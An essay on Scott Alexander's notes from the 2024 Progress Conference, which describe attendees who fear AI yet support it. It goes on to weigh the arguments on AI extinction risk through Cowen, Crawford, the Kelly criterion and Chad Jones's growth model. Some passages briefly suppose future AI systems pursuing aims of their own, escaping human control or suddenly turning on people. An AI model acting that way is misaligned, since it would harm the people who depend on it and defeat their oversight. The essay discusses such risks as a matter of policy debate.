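# Scott Alexander's "Notes From The Progress Studies Conference": accelerationists and AI worriers

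## The 2024 conference and what Alexander reported

*Notes From The Progress Studies Conference* is an essay by Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist who blogs under a pen name, about the first Progress Conference, held in Berkeley, California, on 18 and 19 October 2024. He published it on his blog Astral Codex Ten on 24 October 2024, according to *Events*, an outside index of the blog. Most of the essay is about energy, regulation and the idea that progress slowed around 1970. In a short passage on artificial intelligence (AI), Alexander writes that the people he talked to, whom a reader might expect to want AI as fast as possible, were mostly worried about it, but that most of them still supported it.

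Progress studies is a movement that studies why material progress happens and how to speed it up. The economist Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, the billionaire co-founder of the payments company Stripe, named it in a 2019 article, and the technology entrepreneur Jason Crawford began organising it later that year. Critics objected that historians already studied progress and business schools already studied innovation. Alexander thinks they misunderstood what sort of field it was. He compares it to gender studies, because the studying brings together a network of scientists, activists, entrepreneurs and journalists who want radical change.

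Crawford's Roots of Progress Institute hosted the conference with five partners, including the think tank Institute for Progress and the magazine Works in Progress, according to the announcement of *Progress Conference 2024*. The institute puts attendance at well over 200 on its event page, *Progress Conference 2024*. The event was invitation-only, and more than 300 people applied for about 25 open places.

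The organisers told guests they were welcome whether they identified as "e/acc or EA". E/acc stands for effective accelerationism, the best-known label for accelerationists, who want companies to develop AI as fast as possible. EA stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good. Many of its members count AI among the gravest dangers to humanity. Alexander is prominent among the rationalists, a largely online community close to the effective altruists. Rationalists try to reason better, and they became concerned about the danger from AI early on.

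Some worry about AI was to be expected among these attendees. Arun Rao, who attended in 2024 and 2025, writes in *Inside the Minds Building the Future* that effective altruists and rationalists run the venue, a cluster of old houses named Lighthaven. Collier and Crawford, in *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!*, trace both effective altruism and progress studies to a milieu of "California techies crossed with wonky economists" who see technology as the main thing that shapes human life.

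### Solar, nuclear and the straight line

Alexander begins with the movement's account of the last century. Total factor productivity, the part of economic output that the amount of labour and capital does not explain, grew fast for much of the early twentieth century and then slowed around 1970. Nobody knows why. People have blamed changing social attitudes and over-regulation, and some think the gains from a few big inventions, such as electricity and mass production, had run out. Cowen calls the period since the slowdown the Great Stagnation. Computers kept getting better, but cars and passenger jets changed little. Alexander writes that people would be twice as rich today if growth had kept its earlier pace. That is equivalent to losing about 1.3 percentage points of growth each year from 1970 to 2024, which is hard to notice in any single year.

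Cowen had recently suggested that the stagnation might be ending, citing advances in AI, solar power, space and biotechnology. Alexander calls this bold because the official statistics are "as dull as ever".

Energy takes up more of the essay than any other subject. Everyone at the conference agreed that energy per person should increase a hundredfold within a few decades, with no emissions, but they disagreed about where it should come from. Between 2010 and 2019, the cost of a megawatt-hour rose from $96 to $155 for nuclear power and fell from $378 to $68 for solar. Alexander attributes solar's falling cost to mass production. When the task is to make billions of copies of a small object, competing factories push the price down year after year. Batteries are getting cheaper almost as quickly, so the lack of sunlight at night is less of an obstacle than it was.

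Advocates of nuclear power argued that it could clearly be cheap again, since a megawatt-hour cost about $20 in today's money in the 1960s. With good regulation and small factory-built reactors, they thought the cost could fall as low as $1 within a decade or two. The solar advocates called this cheating because it compares today's solar panels with the reactors of twenty years from now, when solar might also cost $1 to $10. The nuclear advocates replied that they were fairly sure their reactors are physically possible, whereas the prediction of very cheap solar in twenty years rests only on extending a line on a graph.

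Alexander sides with solar because he trusts the trend. He calls himself a lifelong fan of extending lines on graphs and says it would be hypocritical to stop. He adds that a recent article against solar makes the same mistake as many articles against AI, which is to look at the present state of the technology and ignore the trend. He is referring to critics who think AI will not amount to much. The same habit of extending trends that makes him hopeful about solar also makes AI alarming, since someone who expects AI to stall has little reason to fear it.

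His figures imply a slower fall to $1 than he suggested, though. A drop from $378 to $68 in nine years is about 17 per cent a year. At that pace solar reaches $10 around 2029, which fits his guess of "the next few years", but it reaches $1 only around 2041, and he thought that might happen just a few years after it reached $10.

Readers objected too. Within two weeks, in one of the weekly open threads on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander highlighted several comments calling the view of solar he had taken from the conference too optimistic, and added "who could have guessed?" One reader had written about the weather, the solar analyst Jenny Chase about costs, and others about the limits of batteries and the chance that the learning curve would run out. In the comments on the essay itself, one reader pointed to a flaw in the comparison. The solar figure is a "levelized" cost, which covers making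 and installing the panels and prices the electricity they deliver locally while the sun shines, but does not cover supplying power on demand, at any hour, at the far end of a grid. Nuclear plants also run at night, so $155 and $68 are prices for somewhat different goods.

This matters for AI because Alexander formed both impressions by listening to enthusiasts for a weekend.

Apart from energy, the longest part of the essay covers regulations that Alexander and the speakers thought were self-defeating. Short notes follow on housing, self-driving cars, airships and the local trains. Alexander then raises a doubt about the whole enterprise. The one question he had asked at the conference was what happened in 1973. Speakers blamed over-regulation for the slowdown, but regulation had grown steadily, while the graph he was looking at showed an abrupt switch from one steady state to another. The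 speaker answered that it was complicated, and mentioned that public feeling had turned from the technological optimism of the 1960s to pessimism.

Afterwards, Alexander began to doubt the question. The writer Cremieux attributes most of the apparent breaks around 1971 to measurement errors. Alexander finds this plausible, but notes that a graph of energy use has the same bend and that "kilowatts don't inflate". It is also uncertain whether regulation grew steadily. The number of pages in the Code of Federal Regulations did, but the number in the Federal Register has a more suspicious shape.

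Some years earlier, Alexander had mocked a similar gathering for its hubris in thinking people could change long-run trends, which he called the "Gods of Straight Lines". In 2024 he is less inclined to mock, because campaigners for new housing were winning in California and Congress was at least considering making things easier for solar plants. But he sees no change in the productivity trend, grants that it "could still all be hype", and points out that most of the victories people were celebrating had nothing to do with progress studies. He ends by admitting that he is "going off vibes in a notoriously difficult field", which he had half-accused Cowen of doing.

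### The passage on AI

Alexander opens the section on AI by joking that either some sixth sense had drawn him to conversations about AI "like a moth to flame", or everybody at a supposedly general conference was talking about it. He found the mood "more subdued" than one would expect from natural accelerationists. Most of the people he talked to were worried about safety and didn't really know where AI was heading. They also understood the dynamics of an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so that its abilities rise faster and faster. Most of them "continued to awkwardly support AI anyway", out of what he calls a "generic loyalty to Progress".

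He parodies their attitude as the view that AI progress could threaten the future of the human race within ten years, and "if we fight really hard, we can bring that down to five!" He says in the next sentence that he is mocking them. Advocates of progress often say that some good thing, such as a cure or a new kind of reactor, is ten years away and could be five if people pushed. Alexander replaces the good thing with a catastrophe. The joke depends on the same people being both fearful of AI and eager for it.

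Alexander writes that he has "a little of this impulse" too, and will always be a little suspicious of anyone who lacks it. He seems to mean that liking new technology is a healthy reflex even when it misleads people, and probably also that he would give less weight to a warning about AI from someone who disliked technology in general.

The essay's remarks on the mood, including the opening joke, take up about 140 of its roughly 4,000 words. The rest of the AI section is more than twice as long and describes a session on SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that the governor had vetoed the month before.

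Alexander's account is brief and doesn't say how many people he talked to. "Support" could mean wanting AI developers to hurry, opposing laws that would slow them, or being glad that the technology exists, and somebody could be glad of AI and still want strict rules for it. The explanation is his own. He quotes nobody who says they support AI out of loyalty, and some of them presumably had arguments that didn't fit in a joke. "Worried about safety" could mean anything from unease to the conviction that AI could end human life, although the slogan suggests he meant the latter.

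The slogan is also hard to reconcile with his remarks about straight lines, because it assumes that people who fight hard can halve the time to a given level of AI. If trends are as hard to change as Alexander used to think, neither the enthusiasts at Lighthaven nor the worriers could do much to alter the pace of AI, and it would matter little which side people took.

### Other accounts of the mood

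Alexander warns twice that his sample may be unrepresentative, once with the moth and once in a parenthesis about "an unintentional bias". The bias could come from his choice of conversations, or from people bringing him their thoughts about AI risk because he is a well-known rationalist blogger. His write-up is one of seventeen in the Roots of Progress Institute's *Long-form blog posts*, a list of what attendees published afterwards. Some of the others make the weekend sound more cheerful.

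The economics blogger Noah Smith wrote that "pretty much everyone there was a techno-optimist like myself", in a passage that the Roots of Progress Institute reprints. Zachary Karabell, who founded The Progress Network, enjoyed discussions of AI "that don't begin with The Terminator and end with the Matrix". Ben Parry reported that Collison had described progress studies on stage as "a vibe", less an academic discipline than an aesthetic.

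Smith's remark is easy to reconcile with Alexander's, because a techno-optimist can think technology makes life better on the whole while making an exception of one technology, or while fearing it and wanting it anyway. Karabell's account is harder to reconcile, since he was at the same event and came away with the impression that people talked about AI without dread. But a conversation can get to the dangers without starting from killer robots, and with sessions in living rooms and people talking all over the garden, two guests could have heard quite different conversations.

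Others picked out different parts of the essay. *Scott Alexander on the Progress Studies conference*, a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog where Cowen writes, recommended the whole essay but excerpted only the part on regulation. The comments under the essay open with long exchanges about fare gates, tree-planting and desalination. The organisers chose the AI paragraph, including the slogan about ten years and five, as one of a handful of excerpts for their own publicity. They probably wouldn't have done that if they thought it slandered their guests. Their choice is weak evidence that the description was accurate, but it suggests that they found it recognisable, or at least funny.

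The second conference, on 16–19 October 2025, was larger and gave AI a more prominent place. None of the four tracks in 2024 was specifically about AI, but one of the 2025 tracks was called "AI Protopia", where "protopia" means a future that keeps getting a little better. The Roots of Progress Institute's *Progress Conference 2025* page gives an attendance of over 350 and lists keynote speakers including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science and technology office. The institute later published seven talks from the AI track in *AI Protopia*. Their topics include free speech, government, scientific research and how to start an AI company, and judging by the descriptions, none is mainly about catastrophe.

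Accounts of the 2025 mood are correspondingly cheerful. The political analyst Ruy Teixeira found a "fierce and generalized techno-optimism", stronger than anything in the Democratic-leaning circles he knew. Corin Wagen, who runs a company making software for chemists, was surprised by how optimistic the median attendee was about AI for science. Andrew Burleson had expected the Bay Area he remembered from the 2010s, "anxious about perceived existential threats", but found "Pragmatic Optimism". The Roots of Progress Institute excerpts all three accounts on a page meant partly to sell tickets, so the selection probably favors positive impressions.

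Anton Leicht, who followed the AI track, gives a fuller account in an essay for Big Think, the conference's media partner. He describes leading researchers, executives and Kratsios as united in a "staunch belief" in progress through advanced AI. People there worried about delay. One panel discussed how few government employees use AI, and its host, the policy analyst Dean Ball, guessed that the share was "just short of double digits" in per cent. Leicht asks whether slow institutions will stop AI from doing much good outside the laboratory. He also distinguishes the progress movement from accelerationism, writing that the movement's members have faith in disruption but also appreciate "the fences they might tear down".

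The worry that fills Alexander's paragraph is nearly absent from accounts of the following year's conference. The movement may have changed, or drawn a different crowd once the head of OpenAI was on the bill. But the accounts also cover different things. Leicht mostly reports panels, and Wagen reports hopes for science, which a person can hold while also fearing extinction. Alexander was reporting private conversations, where people express ambivalence more readily than on a stage. When he mentioned the conference again in November 2025, in a passage preserved in the index entry *Progress Studies conference*, he called its attendees "bloomers", internet slang for the opposite of doomers. This time he complained about nostalgia, because people who said they looked forward kept holding up the 1920s as a model.

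People expressed fear of AI openly at The Curve, a separate conference about AI held at the same venue. Eli Pariser's *What I Saw Around The Curve* puts its 2025 attendance at about 350, a mixture of leading people from AI companies, safety activists, lobbyists and journalists. *Bending The Curve*, another account of that year's meeting, begins with a scrappy band facing "powerful inhuman entities with alien minds" and then describes an event where "the accelerationists and the worried" mostly get along. Those are two separate groups, whereas Alexander's paragraph describes people who each hold both attitudes.

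The third Progress Conference is scheduled for 8–11 October 2026, with about 400 guests. The Roots of Progress Institute's *Progress Conference 2026* programme has a track on AI and robotics, with talks on drones, humanoid robots and AI for mathematics, and a separate "Security & Resilience" track that groups AI safety with pandemic preparedness and supply chains. The danger from AI is therefore on the public agenda for the first time, though a programme is better evidence of the organisers' interests than of the guests' feelings. The speakers include Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047.

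## The case for pressing on with AI

Alexander attributed the conference-goers' support for AI to "generic loyalty to Progress". Someone who feared AI but still supported it could have given better reasons, starting with the harm that delay does.

### The cost of delay

The harm is easy to overlook because it consists of things that never happen. People in progress studies think it has already happened on a large scale, because they estimate that everyone would be twice as rich if growth had kept its pre-1970 pace. Many of them hope AI will bring that pace back. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and prominent advocate of fast AI development, made a similar argument to the US central bank at a Federal Reserve conference in San Francisco in November 2026. *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy* (Brown, 2026) reports that he warned that regulation could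 limit what AI does for the economy.

The economic loss from delaying AI depends on whether the delay ends. Suppose AI would raise growth from 2 to 5 per cent a year. A one-year delay would leave incomes about 3 per cent lower in every later year than they would have been without it. Rules that held growth at 2 per cent permanently would leave incomes after 24 years at half what they would have been. Opponents of a pause tend to fear a permanent delay, with some reason, because temporary restrictions can last.

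Delays in finding cures lead to deaths as well as financial losses. Cancer kills about ten million people a year. If AI led to treatments that prevented a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean a million more deaths.

But this argument can justify only so much risk. About eight billion people are alive, so a million is about one in eight thousand. If waiting a year lowered the chance of human extinction by more than that, it would save more lives than it lost, even ignoring everyone not yet born. Even if AI could end death altogether, and so save the 60 million or so people who die each year, waiting a year would be worth it if it lowered the risk by about three-quarters of a percentage point. To justify pressing on, the attendees Alexander parodied, who think AI could threaten the human race within ten years, therefore have to believe both that AI will bring cures and that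 waiting would do very little to make it safer.

Nuclear power is the movement's favourite example of caution that did harm. According to Astral Codex Ten, the conference's pro-nuclear faction believes that regulators and environmentalists crippled the industry and condemned the world to fifty more years of fossil fuels. More reactors could have prevented millions of deaths from coal pollution and avoided global warming. Coal killed far more people than reactors did, but those deaths drew little attention and everybody was used to coal. Applied to AI, the lesson is that a frightened public compares a new technology with perfect safety, when it ought to compare it with whatever people will use instead.

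It is hard to deny that this happened to some degree, and Alexander doesn't deny it. But the precedent works because nuclear accidents are limited. Estimates of the deaths from Chernobyl, the worst nuclear accident, range from thousands to tens of thousands, and the rest of the world carried on and could learn from it. Anyone who applies the precedent to AI assumes that an AI disaster would be limited too, which AI worriers deny.

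### Cowen and Alexander on uncertainty

Tyler Cowen gets around this difficulty by denying that anyone can estimate the risk. He made this argument in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, which he posted on 27 March 2023. The online magazine The Free Press reprinted it a few weeks later as *There Is No Turning Back on AI*.

Cowen first claims that almost everyone alive has lived in a bubble "outside of history". Americans have been fairly safe because their country dominates much of the world, and nobody has seen truly radical technological change. AI is about to bring such change, and war may end the safety. He then turns to the printing press, which made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible but also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler and helped cause the wars of religion. Nobody in Gutenberg's day foresaw any of this, yet anyone replaying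 history would choose to have the press.

From this he concludes that the right attitude to AI is "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario, including extinction, is unlikely. He distrusts people who argue themselves into fear, because destruction is easier to describe than the many adjustments by which a society copes, so the longer people talk about the future, the gloomier they get. He does support work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, and has funded some of it.

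Cowen anticipates the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He replies that staying on the ground isn't possible, because the calm period is ending anyway. The choice is between upheaval with the benefits of AI and upheaval without them, so he concludes that "we should take the plunge." Those benefits include help against other existential risks and a longer period of American leadership. He argues that if Americans wait, they will get a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem, and he sees no prospect of an international agreement.

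Alexander replied within days in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), which reduces the argument to the claim that nobody has any idea what will happen, and therefore it will be fine. He then tries to find a stronger version, testing each attempt on an imaginary case in which astronomers spot a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth.

Perhaps Cowen means that things very rarely kill humanity, so without strong evidence people should assume AI won't either. But there is no track record for alien starships, or for machines cleverer than people. Counting a hundred major inventions that didn't wipe out humanity gives a risk of about zero, while counting a dozen occasions on which a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor gives about 100 per cent. Alexander says that choosing between the two lists requires an argument, and that Cowen hasn't given one.

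Or perhaps Cowen means that extinction is one of a hundred possibilities, so its chance is about 1 per cent. By that reasoning, the starship would become safer every time somebody thought of another harmless reason for its visit. Alexander's last guess is that Cowen assigns a probability of zero to anything nobody can prove. He compares this to doctors early in the Covid pandemic who said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people, before anyone had looked for it. Alexander puts his own estimate of extinction from AI at 33 per cent and asks for Cowen's, since "distant possibility" could mean almost anything.

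I think Alexander is right on the point he chose to argue. Ignorance about the future gives no reason to call one particular outcome distant. Cowen isn't consistently agnostic either, because he predicts near the start of his essay that the good will considerably outweigh the bad. The printing press is also a weak guide, since nobody would be left to write the history of an invention that killed everyone.

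A commenter on LessWrong, the rationalists' main forum, found another gap in Cowen's argument while discussing *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*. Cowen uses the difficulty of predicting a technology's long-run effects to dismiss technical arguments about its immediate effects. But engineers can tell that a reactor design might melt down without knowing what nuclear power will do to civilisation.

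But Alexander also makes a small mistake when he says that anyone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50 per cent. AI might kill everyone, leave people alive but powerless, or leave them in charge. At most one of these outcomes can happen, so they can't each have a probability of 50 per cent. Total uncertainty doesn't justify either a high or a low probability, so Alexander's 33 per cent must come from his other beliefs about AI.

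He also doesn't address the strongest part of Cowen's essay, the claim that standing still isn't an option. If slowing down in America only meant that China built advanced AI first, a high estimate of the danger wouldn't by itself be a reason to slow down. This argument depends on whether governments can agree to slow down together, not on anyone's ignorance of the future. That is a political question, and people can investigate it. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to back an international effort to build the tools for a coordinated slowdown. They evidently thought it worth trying, though they also wrote that the tools don't yet exist.

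Noah Smith praised Cowen's essay but rejected one of its premises, writing that people had already been living with truly radical technological change for over a decade (Smith, 2023). If so, that change began long before ChatGPT, and AI is less of a break with the recent past than Cowen suggests.

Cowen seems never to have answered Alexander's starship example. Alexander wanted a number from him, but within about a week of his essay Cowen was asking the worriers for a model. *Can we make sense of AI Doom?* (2023), a blog post from early April, quotes his bafflement at a paper claiming that natural selection favours AIs over humans. His own post was titled "Model this!" By May, according to the episode description he posted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he was arguing that the worriers needed a more convincing case and were too ready to give up freedom to reduce an uncertain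 risk. Cowen's request is reasonable, but it is a different argument from agnosticism, because a model won't help if nobody can foresee the effects of AI.

The argument about rivals has lasted better. In March 2026 Cowen wrote a column called "How to Lose the AI Arms Race". The Free Press' *Tyler Cowen* page summarizes it as saying that governments are tempted to slow AI down, but America's enemies won't.

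### Crawford on agency and safety

Jason Crawford, who runs the conference, gives a reason for optimism that doesn't depend on agnosticism. He calls his philosophy techno-humanism and explains it in *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, which MIT Press will publish, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Jason Crawford* page. In the announcement that Roots of Progress reprints, he bases it on "humanism and agency" and says that technology is good because of what it does for people, not in itself.

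Crawford uses "agency" to mean people's ability to choose how their lives go instead of accepting natural conditions. Foresight Institute's *Jason Crawford on How Technology Expands Human Choice and Control* summarises his view that people control their lives more than ever before, although many feel that technology is running out of control. He would have people stop talking about stopping climate change and work towards a "thermostat for the Earth". On this view, AI is the next large increase in what people can do.

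Crawford also regards safety as a product of progress, though people usually picture it as a brake on technology. Smoke detectors and vaccines are technologies, and a rich society can afford more of them than a poor one. Someone who holds this view can worry about AI and still support it, because making AI safe is part of making it better. Steven Pinker, whose work on the improvement of human life Alexander cites in his conference report, also distinguishes "AI safety" from "AI doom", the expectation of catastrophe, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).

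I think this is the best account of what many of the attendees probably believed, but it has two weak points. Earlier machines added to human agency because they had no aims, and people who fear advanced AI fear that it will pursue aims of its own. Safety improvements have also tended to follow accidents. Engineers learned to build safer boilers and aircraft by studying the ones that exploded or crashed, which works only if enough people survive the first failure. Crawford doesn't assume that technology will become safe without deliberate effort. In *Progress links and short notes, 2025-03-10* (2025), he announced that he would speak at "d/acc Day", an event named after the idea of speeding up defensive technologies first.

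### Would a worrier bet on it?

By 2026 Cowen had moved from discussing what the worriers said to asking why they didn't invest as if they expected a catastrophe.

*Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), a Marginal Revolution post from August, challenges the worriers to keep their ordinary investments and spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options that are far out of the money. A put option is the right to sell a share or an index at a fixed price before a certain date. If that price is far below today's, the option is cheap and pays off only if the market crashes. The science writer Tom Chivers had called betting against the market pointless, presumably because nobody could collect the winnings if the world ended. The post replies that most of the bad scenarios would begin with a period of alarm, when markets would fall and the owner could cash in. If the catastrophe never comes, the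 worriers will have spent the money on insurance they didn't need. Few of them buy these options, and Cowen suspects that they haven't thought their views through.

The journalist Matthew Yglesias replied that the worriers do invest according to their beliefs, which lead them to buy. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, Yglesias (2026) writes that people worried about safety have given him mostly bullish advice. They told him to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, which he did, and to get a job at the AI company Anthropic and be paid partly in stock, which he didn't. Both were profitable tips. Some of them recommend call options on index funds, which pay off if the market soars.

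His explanation is that AI worriers believe that AI will become transformatively powerful and that this has a real chance of killing everyone. The second belief drives their politics, but the first, which enthusiasts share, matters more for their investments. Financially, the opposite of a worrier is someone who thinks AI is a bubble. Yglesias admits it is "a little embarrassing" for the worriers to look so much like optimists.

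He is right that the worriers have been betting on their beliefs, but that doesn't fully answer Cowen's suggestion. Somebody who expects either a boom or a disaster can buy both calls and puts, and make money if the market moves far enough in either direction. A worrier who buys only calls must think puts are overpriced, or expect the disaster to come without a market crash first. Either view is possible. If AI systems suddenly turned on people after years of excellent profits, share prices might be at a record the day before.

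The challenge tests whether the worriers mean what they say, not whether they are right, since people can fail to act on a true belief. But it does show that the two sides disagree little about what AI will be able to do, which helps explain how Alexander's companions could talk like worriers and still be enthusiasts.

### Is an intelligence explosion near?

A supporter of AI can share the worriers' fears in principle and still think the danger is a long way off. Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer, argues that no intelligence explosion is near. He has been sceptical since at least 2014, when he pointed out in his essay "The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears" that a company like Intel is already a kind of superhuman intelligence, in which thousands of engineers use the latest computers to design better ones. That loop had run for decades and produced steady improvement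 without an explosion. The difficulty of designing a better mind may also grow faster than the designer's intelligence, in which case each round of improvement would be smaller than the last.

Naam's example was of a loop that kept progress steady, but many people inside the leading AI companies now expect progress to speed up. *Pacing the Frontier*, signed by employees of these companies, says that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI abilities might then outpace anyone's capacity to understand or control the systems. Dawn Song, who signed it, adds that "the pace of progress is itself accelerating".

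This doesn't refute Naam, because progress can accelerate when companies spend more on chips and staff. The signatories themselves say it is hard to predict how much automated research would speed up progress. AI might take over the easier parts of the research and then get stuck on the rest. But anyone who supported AI in 2024 because the loop seemed remote has less reason to feel safe now that the companies best placed to build it think they may be close.

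Some people think we have already passed the threshold. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who imagines sending a few weeks of 2026 news back twenty years. Aaronson is sure his younger self would have recognised the start of the Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence begins to transform everything. He adds that it is "wildly unevenly distributed", since he still unloads the dishwasher. This mixture of wonder and terror now appears on the movement's best-known blog, Marginal Revolution, which Alex Tabarrok writes with Cowen.

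Noah Smith thinks the intelligence explosion is the wrong question. There are good reasons to set it aside, since AI can do good or harm without one. A model can help find a drug without improving itself, and according to Song's comment in *Pacing the Frontier*, AI agents can already find and exploit weaknesses in real software. But the explosion still matters to the argument about delay. If progress stays steady, people can press on and correct their mistakes as they appear, but if it keeps accelerating, they will have less time to correct each one.

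Economists have begun to take sides too, though mostly over what to do about growth. In July 2026, sixteen Nobel laureates joined other economists and AI researchers in signing a statement. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's release, *We Must Act Now* (2026), describes it as a call to prepare for a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution. Smith declined a friend's request to sign. His explanation, *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)* (2026), begins with the "Politician's Fallacy": something must be done, this is something, therefore it must be done.

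In October another group of technology leaders and economists issued a statement against alarm about AI. Moran (2026), in *Tech Leaders and Economists Push Back Against AI Alarmism*, reports that they described a future of high growth and stressed the benefits for the economy and education. But even in this friendly account, they favour "cautious" growth in AI, which is much less than an accelerationist would want.

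## The case for slowing AI and speeding up everything else

Someone who wants cheaper energy, more housing and faster medical research can also want AI to slow down, if AI differs from the rest in a way that matters. Alexander described such a difference in "Kelly Bets On Civilization", a 2023 essay on Astral Codex Ten. In it, he responds to the argument that if earlier generations were wrong to fear nuclear reactors, people now are probably wrong to fear AI. He agrees about the reactors and calls technology in general "a great bet", but says that nobody should stake everything they have, even on a great bet.

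### Never staking everything

The title refers to the Kelly criterion, a rule for gamblers that John Kelly of Bell Labs published in 1956. It gives the share of their money they should stake when they can bet again and again:

f = p − (1 − p)/b

Here f is the share to stake, p is the probability of winning, and b is the profit on each dollar staked if the bet wins. At even money b is 1, so a gambler with a 60 per cent chance of winning should stake 0.6 − 0.4, or 20 per cent.

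A gambler who stakes everything on this bet ten times in a row multiplies their expected wealth about sixfold (1.2 to the tenth power). But that average comes entirely from the 0.6 per cent chance that they win all ten times and end up with 1,024 times their starting wealth. Otherwise they lose everything. A gambler who stakes 20 per cent of their current wealth each time has an expected gain of only 48 per cent, but they never go broke, and with six wins and four losses, the most likely result, they finish 22 per cent ahead.

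Alexander compares developing a technology to placing a bet, in which an AI catastrophe would lose the whole stake but a reactor accident only part of it. If people try ten technologies like nuclear power, each with a 50% chance of going badly, they will suffer some accidents but end up much richer. If they try ten like AI at the same odds, there is a 1,023 in 1,024 chance that everyone dies. Housing and most of medicine are like nuclear power because people can recover from mistakes, as when a city that builds the wrong flats builds different ones later.

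Several readers objected that the Kelly rule assumes every doubling of money is worth the same. Alexander had asked them to imagine somebody who values each extra dollar as much as the last, and that person should stake everything. The readers were right about the mathematics, but their objection doesn't weaken the analogy much, since few people would accept a 40 per cent chance of extinction for a 60 per cent chance of doubling everyone's income.

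A worse problem with the formula is that it is too strict. However large the prize, f never reaches 1 unless the gambler is certain to win. So the formula forbids every bet that could end in extinction, even if the chance is one in a billion, and by that standard nobody could have tried the first vaccine. Kelly's rule explains why extinction is different from other losses, but it can't be used to decide how small a risk of extinction is acceptable.

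Readers also doubted that AI is an all-or-nothing bet. One wrote that there is no "one big button called 'AI research'", and argued that the chess program Stockfish, ChatGPT and the image generator Stable Diffusion were separate bets. Since they turned out well, the Kelly criterion would support making bigger ones. This is a fair description of AI up to 2023, but the argument fails if some later system is the first that could take control away from people, unless people can already tell from the smaller systems how it will behave.

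Other readers argued that waiting has its own downsides. One said that giving up a technology is the real 100 per cent bet, because it makes sense only for someone certain that the technology would be bad. This objection works against a permanent ban, but not against a delay, since the technology can still be built later. Another pointed out that a gambler can avoid further risk by leaving the casino, but if a cautious developer holds back, somebody else may still build advanced AI.

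A delay might also turn into a ban by accident. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on continued investment that would be hard to restart, so a pause now would probably bring on an "AI winter", a long collapse in funding. For wolajacy, never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. But AI went through such winters in the 1970s and around 1990, and funding returned both times.

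### How much risk is worth taking

Chad Jones, a Stanford economist who spoke at the 2024 conference, does put a price on extinction. In the simplest model in his working paper, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, has society choose how many years to run AI. While AI runs, consumption per person, c, grows at a rate g, and every year there is a probability δ that everyone dies. When society switches it off, both the growth and the danger end, and people carry on at the standard of living they have reached. They should stop when

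g = δ·u(c)/(c·u′(c))

Here u(c) is how much a person gets out of a year of life at consumption c, and u′(c) is how much one more unit of consumption would add. The fraction is the value of a year of life, measured in years' worth of consumption. The left side is the gain from another year of AI, and the right side is the expected loss. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and their lives are worth more dollars, so the right side grows until it is time to stop.

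In Jones's illustration, AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent annual risk of extinction, and a year of life is currently worth about six years' consumption. Society should then stop using AI once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how fast people tire of consumption. When consumption rises by 1 per cent, the value of one more unit falls by γ per cent.

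| γ | Consumption when society stops | Years of running AI | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.6 times | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.3 times | 2.4 | 2% |

When γ is 1, each doubling of income is worth as much as the one before, as in the Kelly rule, and society accepts a one-in-three risk of human extinction over forty years. When γ is 2, no amount of wealth could make life more than about a sixth better, so there is little reason to take the risk. Two people could therefore agree about everything AI will do and still disagree about whether to build it, because one places more value on becoming fifty times richer.

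They would agree not to start if the danger were large enough. A year of life is already worth six years' consumption, so whatever γ is, society shouldn't start unless growth is more than six times the annual risk. At 10 per cent growth, the limit on risk is about 1.7 per cent a year. Alexander estimates a 33 per cent chance of extinction from AI. Spread evenly over ten years, that comes to about 4 per cent a year, and growth would have to exceed 24 per cent to justify it.

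The same figures justify large sacrifices for safety. The life of someone with forty years left is worth about 240 years of consumption, so they should be willing to give up more than two years' worth to avoid a 1 per cent chance of extinction. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025), a set of lecture slides, lists a newer paper on how much to spend on reducing the risk.

The answer changes if AI also lengthens lives, because people are then weighing the risk of death against longer life, and γ hardly matters. A person with a 1 per cent chance of dying each year can expect to live about another hundred years. If AI halved that chance, they could expect two hundred, and if they cared only about years of life, they would accept up to a 50 per cent risk of immediate death. If they discounted future years at 1 per cent a year, they would still accept 25 per cent. Longer life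 is therefore a better argument for continuing to develop AI than any amount of economic growth.

But it compares having AI now with never having it, and it counts only people who are already alive. Waiting a year does far less harm than never having AI, even if AI would end death altogether.

Jones's basic model can't be used to decide whether to wait, because it assumes a fixed annual risk, so nothing people do before switching AI on makes it safer in the model. *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*, a commentary for effective altruists, adds the option of pausing first. Its author announced in August 2025 that a coding error had affected the results on pauses, and that with the corrected code, some pause is worthwhile in cases where the original table showed none.

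### Pacing the frontier

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, a leading AI company that makes the Claude models. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Yet Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called in September for AI companies to make their models more capable at a slower rate, arguing that more time would make AI safer.

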